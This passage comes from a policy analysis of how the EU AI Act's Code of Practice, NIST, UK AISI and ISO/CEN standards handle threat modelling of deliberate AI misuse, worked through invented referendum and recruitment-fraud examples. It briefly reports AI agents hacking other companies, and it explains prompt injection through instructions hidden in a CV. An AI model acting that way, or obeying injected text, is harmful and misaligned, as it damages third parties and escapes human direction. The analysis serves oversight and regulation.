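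A developer of open models can't rely on this argument, because users can remove the safeguards. Open models also limit how long the argument is useful to developers of closed models. UK AISI found in 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Good safeguards on a closed model may therefore give defenders only about half a year to fix their systems before attackers can get similar help from open models. Open models can also be far cheaper. The Decoder reported that one long test run cost about $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

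### Testing models and writing guidelines

Under the draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, each developer writes its own threat profiles and chooses its own tests. UK AISI writes its own threat models and can put many companies' models through the same tests. It can therefore make comparisons that two developers' separate records would not allow, such as one showing a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to get round two models' safeguards. But any blind spot UK AISI has can affect its tests of every model.

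NIST's draft is more useful than UK AISI's five steps to a developer writing a threat profile from scratch. The five steps concentrate on safeguards, and a developer can take the safeguard requirement from its existing safety policy. If that policy is vague about attackers, the developer could follow all five steps and still test against the wrong attackers.

The two roles overlap, since UK AISI published its view of the most urgent technical practices for frontier developers in October 2026, and the American centre also tests models. In the summer they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A developer can also combine their written work by organising its threat profiles under NIST's headings and using the template by Goemans and colleagues to check that each test is relevant to one of those profiles.

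## The EU Code of Practice: scenarios, risk modelling and risk estimates

NIST and UK AISI can only advise developers about misuse, but the European Union legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks, including misuse. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet this requirement. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers list the risks, write scenarios for them, run tests, estimate the risks and then decide whether to release the model. Developers that sign the Code report the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

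### Which developers Articles 51 and 55 cover

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the location of the company's headquarters makes no difference.

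The threshold may cover more companies than the Code's drafters expected. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest it.

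Article 55 requires the companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. The Code describes how to meet these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) ties its first three commitments to Article 55, but states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A signatory that followed every measure would therefore start from a strong position in a dispute with the AI Office, but could still lose.

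By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. The list doesn't show exactly which companies accepted the safety chapter because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter is optional for companies that neither build a model with systemic risk nor intend to.

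### What the Commission can enforce

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It still has to wait until August 2027 to enforce them for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. For newer models, the AI Office has four main powers:

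- It can demand documents and other information under Article 91.
- It can evaluate a model under Article 92, with independent experts if it wants, and demand access to the model and its source code.
- It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93.
- It can seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained.

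For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers practical details such as how developers give access to a model and how they can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

A separate delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems does not directly affect these powers. Those rules include Article 9 on risk management and rely on harmonised standards.

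### Identifying the risks (Measure 2.1)

A signatory first has to look for systemic risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. It also has to include four risks that the drafters chose in advance.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Is there always a human attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Helping people carry out attacks or cause accidents | No, because it includes accidents |
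| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | No |
| Cyber offence | Helping people carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Usually |
| Harmful manipulation | Helping someone distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do | Usually |

The Code's descriptions of CBRN and cyber risks include both "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and significantly increasing the possible impact. A developer therefore has to consider skilled attackers as well as beginners, whereas the weapons example in Executive Order 14110 mentioned only non-experts. "Significantly" implies a baseline, as "substantially" does in the order, but the Code doesn't specify one.

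Two appendices help developers look for other risks. Appendix 1.2 sets three essential tests: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. They include 14 capabilities, such as using tools or planning far ahead, and 10 tendencies ("propensities"), such as making things up. Another 13 concern the model's circumstances, including the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it, which is the closest the list comes to describing a threat actor.

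The first essential test probably excludes much ordinary crime. The drafters mention sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults as examples to consider. But people were already making such images with small models in 2024, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. The EU has separately banned AI systems that generate such material, with effect from 2 December 2026. In the case of the invoice gang, a developer could similarly and reasonably argue that better fraudulent emails don't need a frontier model, though the argument is weaker if only the newest models can run thousands of convincing conversations at once.

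### Writing the scenarios (Measure 2.2)

For each risk, signatories then have to "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail" under Measure 2.2, which is a single sentence. The Code of Practice defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk might materialise. It doesn't require the actor, chain of tasks or harm that NIST asks for in its draft.

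A developer writing a scenario for harmful manipulation could write, "Someone uses the model to mislead voters." A more specific scenario would describe a political consultancy with eight staff, €300,000 and six months that wants to change the result of a referendum. The consultancy runs fake social media accounts, through which the model holds long private conversations with 400,000 undecided voters without revealing that it is an AI.

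Both are scenarios in the Code's sense. The AI Office could object that the first is not "appropriate", a word the glossary ties to the needs of the assessment, because it is vague and gives the later steps little to build on. But a developer that wrote only the second might miss a foreign intelligence service with a hundred times the budget. The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios.

The Code is much more precise about people who might steal a model than about people who might misuse it. Under Commitment 6, a signatory must specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outside groups not backed by a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. This is a good description of a threat actor, and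 developers could describe misusers the same way. A model is exempt from this security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

### Gathering information and testing (Measures 3.1 and 3.2)

Measure 3.1 covers what the developer can learn without testing its own model. Sources include past incidents, expert interviews, forecasts, and analyses of what rival models can do. For the referendum scenario, the developer might look at how quickly social media companies have removed networks of fake accounts and how close past referendums were. The depth of the research should suit the risk. Signatories don't have to ask intelligence agencies for information, but they must take account of anything relevant that the AI Office sends them.

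Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines state-of-the-art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what developers of these models accept as best. Signatories must include some open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model without a fixed list of tasks. They can choose among other methods, including uplift studies and substitutes for classified tests.

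Appendix 3 requires results to be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Evaluators need relevant expertise, enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Twenty days should be enough for automated tests but is probably too short for a laboratory uplift trial with novices, and signatories have to allow more time when the method requires it.

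Evaluators also have to get at least as much out of the model as the misuse actors in the scenario could. If the consultancy could retrain the model on transcripts of successful political canvassing, for example, the evaluators should be able to do something comparable. A developer can't avoid this work by describing only unskilled attackers, because the general requirement for state-of-the-art effort still applies.

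Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators for each systemic risk. This goes further than NIST's second draft, where independence was only one consideration in choosing a red team. Signatories may go without outside evaluators if they search early and find nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer without outside evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

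### Modelling the risk (Measure 3.3)

Signatories must then "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", "build on the systemic risk scenarios" and take account of what they learned in the earlier steps. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the paths by which a risk might materialise. It adds that people often call this "threat modelling", a term the drafters avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

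The table shows a simple version for the referendum scenario, with invented figures and one national vote a year.

| Step | Figure | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| A group like this makes an attempt in a given year | 30% | Police, social media companies and researchers |
| Social media companies fail to remove the accounts in time | 20% | Records of past campaigns |
| The conversations change people's votes | 2% of 400,000 people, or 8,000 | A trial with volunteers |
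| The other side would otherwise have won by fewer than 16,000 votes | 1% | Past results |

The last figure uses 16,000 because each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. The chance that such a campaign changes a result is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.06% a year.

A developer can test only one of these steps directly, the model's persuasiveness. If the model changed 4% of votes instead of 2%, the margin it could overturn would double to 32,000 and the risk would roughly double. But if social media companies missed 80% of such campaigns instead of 20%, the risk would be four times as high. A good persuasion study would therefore not reduce the most important uncertainty, and the developer would learn more from asking those companies what share of campaigns they catch.

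The Code's drafters didn't name any risk modelling methods that count as state of the art. The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues proposed for phishing plausibly qualify. The weakest methods that would qualify are harder to identify, but signatories that rely on a state-of-the-art method must keep a justification for choosing it. The AI Office can ask to see this justification.

### Estimating probability and severity (Measure 3.4)

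Measure 3.4 requires signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", with no exception for risks that are hard to measure, such as manipulation. But the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so very different statements about the referendum could satisfy the measure.

| Form | The developer's estimate | What a reader still can't tell |
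|---|---|---|
| Score in words | Moderate | Whether the harm is likely, severe or both |
| Matrix in words | Probability: unlikely. Impact: high | What "unlikely" means |
| Matrix in numbers | 0.015–0.24% a year, for one overturned national vote | Which values in the range are most plausible |
| Probability distribution | Probably about 0.06% a year, with a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.24% | Whether the assumptions behind it are sound |

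The range in the third row comes from varying the social media companies' failure rate from 5% to 80%. The Code's own examples include "moderate" and "critical", so a developer may stop at the first row. That makes the requirement much easier to meet, but it also makes the result much harder to use, because two companies that both report a "moderate" risk might disagree by a factor of a hundred without anyone noticing.

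Numbers aren't always better than plain ratings, since a developer could guess all four figures in the referendum model. But the AI Office could at least question each figure, as it could with a Bayesian network. Developers can also give both a number and a plain rating, and the AI Office should encourage them to do so.

### Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5)

Developers can compare their predictions with what happens once people are using the model. Suggested methods include collecting users' reports, watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A developer that runs its own products on the model must monitor those too.

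Signatories also have to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering (its chain of thought), the evaluators can see that too. A company generally can't block or delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days. These rights are unusually strong, but the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

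Developers can also check their scenarios against real incidents. If a signatory learns that its model led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cyberattack, it has five days to send the AI Office a first report describing the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The deadline is two days if the model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the chain of events doesn't match any of the developer's scenarios, that would be a good reason to add a new scenario.

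The AI Office also discusses monitoring with signatories in a taskforce it chairs, which aims to make them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office considered how information on real use and behaviour could support both monitoring and risk assessment. Such information could complement tests before release. In the referendum scenario, for example, a developer might find that many accounts hold thousands of near-identical political conversations, which no persuasion trial could have shown.

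### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4)

Signatories must set and justify criteria for acceptable risk. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers that the developer defines in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. Developers may add risk estimates to the definition.

The imaginary developer might base its tiers on the trial with volunteers. A model would reach Tier 1 if conversations with it changed the voting intentions of at least 1% of participants, and Tier 2 if they changed those of at least 3%. At 2%, the developer's model is in Tier 1.

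The developer then has to include a safety margin for improvements after the test, weaknesses in the test, and safeguards that fail. If a determined consultancy could make the model 50% more persuasive, the true figure would be 3%, and the developer should apply its planned Tier 2 safeguards.

These tiers are easy to test, but a decision based on them can leave out parts of the risk model. In the referendum example, the largest uncertainty was how many campaigns social media companies miss, and a tier based on persuasiveness doesn't include that. If those companies stopped looking for fake accounts, the risk could rise fourfold while the AI model stayed in Tier 1. Signatories have to consider their whole analysis when they decide, so they shouldn't ignore such a change, but adding the risk estimate to the tier would explicitly link the decision to the risk model.

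The European Commission's published text also requires developers to forecast when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. These forecasts go into the company's Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out its general approach, so the AI Office gets some warning of such models.

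If the risk is not acceptable, a signatory can't proceed. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is much firmer than NIST's second draft, which dropped the first draft's risk thresholds. But the signatory still chooses its own risk tiers, and it may already have seen early test results when it settles its Framework, which it must do at least two weeks before release. Later changes would at least be documented, because every update needs a version number and an explanation, and the AI Office receives it within five working days.

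### What the AI Office sees in a Model Report

Signatories put the results in a Model Report and give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The table lists the parts most relevant to misuse.

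| Contents of the report | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|
| Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that view | Whether any of those conditions has since come about |
| Results of the risk modelling, with the estimates | Whether the steps and figures support the conclusion |
| Risks with safeguards in place, compared with risks when evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities | How far the decision depends on safeguards |
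| Results of relevant tests, and how evaluators ran and scored them | Whether the evaluators tried as hard as a real attacker would |
| At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Whether refusals or software faults lowered the scores |
| Outside evaluators' reports, if available, or the reason there were no such evaluators | Whether the company looked for them properly |
| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | Whether the assessment will soon be out of date |

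The third row compares two states of the same model, so it shows the effect of the safeguards but not the marginal risk. A developer can, and probably should, report this comparison as well and state its baseline.

The list of contents doesn't include the scenarios as a separate item, although a description of the modelling results would be hard to follow without them. The AI Office may have to ask for the full set. It can also ask for the developer's records of key decisions, which would show, for example, why the developer left out the foreign intelligence service.

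If a software fault spoiled 5% of the attempts in a test, five random examples would have only a 23% chance of including a spoiled one, while 60 would have a 95% chance. The AI Office can demand a larger sample, and should do so routinely for important tests.

Signatories have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions. They also have to update it when something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. Signatories publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. They may remove sensitive material from it.

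### The "similarly safe" exemption

A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must have no materially different risk scenarios, must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also know the existing model well, which is easy if it built that model.

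The exemption applies to one risk at a time. Where it applies, the developer does not have to use outside evaluators before release or give others free access afterwards. If it applies to every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to assess the model and explain in its report why the exemption applies.

This is sensible for a small update, since repeating every outside test would take up scarce evaluators' time for little benefit. But developers may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk, and these increases can add up. If a model scored 2% in the persuasion trial, ten successive models could each score 0.1 percentage points higher than the last, and the tenth would reach 3%. The developer's own tiers should catch this, but outside evaluators might not have examined any of the ten. An AI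 Office official reviewing the tenth report should ask for a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the older model without having gone through the Code's process, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This exemption is now of little use to frontier developers, because their new models score far higher than those older models. The scenario condition also makes vague scenarios convenient for developers, because "someone misleads voters" will fit almost any later model.

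### From the first draft to the final text

The drafting took a little over nine months. According to a timeline from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), about 1,000 people took part in the opening event on 30 September 2024, and the experts produced drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025. The experts had little time for consultation between versions, and participants had two weeks to comment in writing on the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

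The Code's structure changed most visibly between drafts. Four working groups wrote the early drafts, with separate groups for assessing risks, reducing them technically and governing them inside a company. The final safety chapter combines these three groups' work, so a scenario from the first step is now used in the tests, the acceptance decision and the report. The chairs said the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mainly aimed to streamline the structure, clarify and simplify the text, and add essential details. They promised further changes in response to comments.

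The Commission published the final version of the Code on 10 July 2025, less than a month before the duties began. The chairs wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, emergency updates in very rare cases, and guidance from the AI Office between reviews. The AI Office could use this guidance to specify which risk modelling methods currently count as state of the art, without revising the Code.

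### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

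They followed several security incidents involving AI agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report (described in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act reaches that far. These cases seem closer to loss of control than to misuse, so they may be a poor guide to how the AI Office will judge a scenario with a human attacker.

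Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the office's safety unit. If 15 developers each sent four new or updated reports a year, the office would have to read more than one a week while also testing models and pursuing investigations. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the office, which has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs had requested.

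*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still partly set the criteria by which the AI Office judges them, so access to their information is not enough. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible. The criticism is slightly overstated for the Code's signatories, which have to justify their acceptance criteria and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office. It applies better to the public, who may see only a summary, and to comparisons between companies. Two developers can follow the same eight steps with different scenarios, tiers and forms of estimate, and the AI Office would then have to work out whether their models differ or only their methods.

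## ISO/IEC and European standards: where deliberate misuse fits

The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU relies on harmonised standards, most of which CEN and CENELEC are still writing. These standards draw on two older traditions, organisational risk management and product safety, and deliberate misuse doesn't fit easily into either.

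### Organisational risk and product safety

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. For a bakery that wants to open a second shop, a fire, a rent rise and a new competitor are all risks. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000's risk management process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI.

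ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives guidance on writing safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In product safety, a toaster manufacturer has to consider people who poke a knife into the slot as well as people making toast. Article 9 of the AI Act follows this tradition. It requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name, to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

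The two traditions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a company sells an AI tool that ranks job applications. A gang opens an account, advertises fake jobs, uses the tool to find applicants who seem short of money, and charges them a "visa fee". In this invented example, 300 people a year lose €2,000 each, or €600,000 in total. The company estimates that it has a 5% chance each year of a scandal costing it €1 million, an expected loss of €50,000 a year. Identity checks on new customers would cost €100,000 a year and prevent two-thirds of the fraud.

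If the company counts only its own losses, the checks save it at most €50,000 and aren't worth buying. If it counts the applicants' losses, they save €400,000. ISO 31000 allows the second calculation, because a company can choose to make public safety one of its objectives, whereas Article 9 makes harm to people the starting point.

### A careless recruiter and a determined gang

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose", but which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

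A careless user easily meets both parts. For example, a recruiter at a hotel chain is told to read every application, but four hundred arrive in one morning, so the recruiter rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. Parents who took several years off work may never be considered fairly. Any provider should expect busy people to take this shortcut.

The gang's use is harder to classify. It is outside the intended purpose if the instructions describe hiring for real jobs. If the instructions describe only a tool that ranks applicants by whatever criteria the customer chooses, the gang could arguably be using it as intended, but Article 9 also covers foreseeable risks from intended use. Either way, the answer depends on whether the company should have foreseen that a criminal would use the tool.

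There is a reasonable argument that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" need not include deliberate misuse. Guide 51's definition refers to "readily predictable" behaviour, and its examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, which suggest mistakes and physical limits rather than deliberate misuse. Recital 65 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, also uses "readily predictable". Recital 110, which discusses general-purpose models, explicitly mentions "intentional misuse", but Article 9 does not.

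Other readings of the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also cover the gang. The draft European standard on risk management, available in part through iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, repeats the definition and adds a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has the same note. The note supports including the gang, but it might cover only people like the hotel recruiter, who ignored the instructions intentionally but meant no one harm.

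A second note in the draft extends foreseeable behaviour to "all types of relevant users", and the draft defines a user as a person who interacts with the deployed system. The gang members interact with the tool, so they are users. To exclude them, a provider would have to argue that criminals are not "relevant" users.

The best argument for including the gang is that people already know about this kind of fraud. Fake job advertisements are much older than AI, so a company selling recruitment software can foresee them. An unfamiliar crime may become foreseeable after the first reported case, and Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks they find through monitoring after release.

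But this reading favours common crimes over rare ones. Fraud that happens every week is plainly foreseeable, while an attack that nobody has attempted may not be, even if it could kill thousands of people. A misuse threat model has to include both, and rare attacks are often the main reason for writing one.

Including the gang in the assessment doesn't guarantee a safeguard either. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or through technical information. Identity checks on customers may not fall into either category. The step that requires safeguards also refers to the risks of intended use and doesn't mention misuse. Recital 65 encourages, but does not require, providers to train a system further against foreseeable misuse where appropriate.

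### What ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 put on paper

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following it. It suggests identifying assets, sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences. The assets can belong to the organisation, individuals or society, and the company should assess the consequences for each of the three separately. The recruitment company could record the applicants' losses as well as its own.

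The guidance discusses malicious people mainly as attackers of the AI system, for example by corrupting its training data or stealing the model. A gang that pays for a subscription and gets an accurate ranking does not attack the system. The company could list the gang as a source of risk, but it would have to think of the gang without prompting from the guidance.

Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, which requires the company to assess and treat its AI risks and keep a "statement of applicability" explaining which controls it uses and why it left others out. The company must also assess how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies, and document the result. This impact assessment is the most useful requirement in the two standards for addressing deliberate misuse.

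| Question in a misuse threat model | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse the system? | No dedicated entry | No dedicated entry |
| How would they do it? | Possible events, in general terms | "Foreseeable misuse", in general terms |
| What does the system add to their existing tools? | No dedicated entry | No dedicated entry |
| Who suffers? | The organisation, individuals and society | Individuals, groups and societies |
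| How likely and how serious is it? | Yes, by the organisation's own criteria | Yes, by the organisation's own criteria |

The recruitment company could write, "Customers may misuse the tool for fraud. Our terms forbid this. Risk: low." Or it could describe the gang, the fake advertisements, the ranking, the fee and the 300 victims. An auditor would probably prefer the second entry. They might ask for evidence to support the first entry's "low" rating, but would struggle to find a clause that the entry violates.

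An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also has limited legal value in Europe. CEN and CENELEC put the standard to their members for adoption early in 2026, but they do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Certification would therefore not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

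### The draft on risk management

The most important document for Article 9 is prEN 18228, the draft mentioned above from CEN and CENELEC's joint technical committee on AI (JTC 21). It follows the product safety tradition and explicitly does not cover managing the risks that organisations face. Under the draft, a provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, checks whether the controls work, and keeps the records in a risk management file.

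The main terms come from Guide 51, with some changes. They fit the recruiter and the gang as follows.

| Term in the draft | Careless recruiter | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, a potential source of harm | Scores that undervalue people with career breaks | Rankings that show who is desperate for work |
| Hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard | The recruiter rejects low scorers unread | Applicants send their details to a false employer |
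| Harm | Unfair treatment | Lost savings and abuse of personal data |

The table works for both the recruiter and the gang, but it has no row for the person who causes the harm. That matters little for the recruiter, because most recruiters are busy in much the same way, but a great deal for the gang, because it will respond to safeguards. If the company blocks one account, a gang with €50 may give up, while a gang with €50,000 will buy 20 more accounts. Providers also have to identify risk scenarios, and a careful provider could use them to describe the gang's skills and money.

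The draft covers victims in much more detail than attackers. Its section of terms for people defines users, stakeholders, affected persons, vulnerable groups and the organisations that may represent them, but has no term for an attacker. The entry on vulnerable groups has seven notes, one of which covers people, such as some job applicants, whose livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions.

Several of these definitions also depend on the disputed phrase. A person counts as "affected" only if the system harms them during its intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the provider decides that the gang's misuse was not reasonably foreseeable, the people the gang robbed are not affected persons under the draft, and the provider has less reason to consult anyone who represents them.

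The definition of harm sets another limit. It covers injury to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights, which can be economic. Damage to property counts only if it could lead to one of these. The definition probably covers an applicant who loses their savings and their privacy, but probably not a company that pays a false invoice. A provider could therefore leave much business fraud out of the assessment.

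Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify an acceptable level. The EU Code leaves the same choice to developers of general-purpose models, but requires them to define measurable tiers.

### The draft on cybersecurity

Attackers are much more prominent in CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*. It supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Under the draft, providers identify the system's assets, vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks are relevant, choose measures and test them. It has separate clauses on documenting threats and on how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has.

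That last clause is a step towards a proper description of the actor. An attacker who knows how a model works can often find a weakness faster than one who sees only its answers, so the results of a test that ignores this difference are hard to interpret. The attacker's skill, money, time and motive also matter, but none of them has its own clause.

The draft would help the recruitment company if a rejected applicant hid instructions in a CV telling the tool to rank that CV first, which the draft defines as an "indirect prompt injection". The draft would also help if the gang typed instructions to make the tool reveal applicants' home addresses against its owner's wishes, which is a direct prompt injection. But the gang is an authorised customer. If it just asks for a ranking and gets one, nobody has exploited a vulnerability, and the applicants lose their money even though the system is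 secure.

The two drafts may also leave a gap. The cybersecurity draft doesn't set up a separate risk management system, so its findings feed into the provider's overall one. The risk management draft accepts cyber threats as hazards or causes of hazards. A provider could therefore leave all malicious people to its security team, which would look for intruders, while the team assessing misuse looked for careless users. Neither team would then be responsible for malicious customers. Explicitly assigning them to one team would close the gap with little effort.

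### Timetable and the delay to the AI Act

The standards are late. The risk management draft was due to go to national members for comment in February 2025 but went out only in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work.

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026 |
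| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft from May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft from May 2026, with publication planned for 30 March 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) gives the July date. ETUC reported that in January the draft standard failed to win enough support from national members, either by number of votes or by population, and that the committee had to work through 1,288 comments.

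Members consult on each draft in their own countries during the enquiry stage. In Germany, the enquiry on the risk management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC may skip the formal vote and publish. They would then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition might therefore lack a clearer statement about criminals, even if someone asked for one in the autumn.

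The risk management draft also incorporates requirements from another unfinished standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July, a list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), showed that the committee had since divided these subjects among three documents. The drafters will have to keep the references consistent.

A published standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the law and cited it in the Official Journal.

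*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for products listed in Annex I by 12 months to 2 August 2028.

The risk management standard should now arrive about eight months before recruitment tools must comply with Article 9, whereas under the old timetable it would have arrived almost eight months after. Even if the draft fails its enquiry and takes as long to fix as the quality management standard did, about five and a half months, CEN and CENELEC could adopt it in late April 2027. The Commission would then have about seven months to review it. Until the compliance date, providers have no duty under Article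 9 to assess misuse of these tools, however foreseeable it is.

Outsiders can't easily follow the drafting. ETUC noted that ongoing projects are confidential, and the German edition of the risk management draft costs at least €173.40. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to press for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. But a fraud investigator who could explain how gangs abuse recruitment tools may not see the clause on misuse in time to comment on it.

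### Standards for general-purpose models

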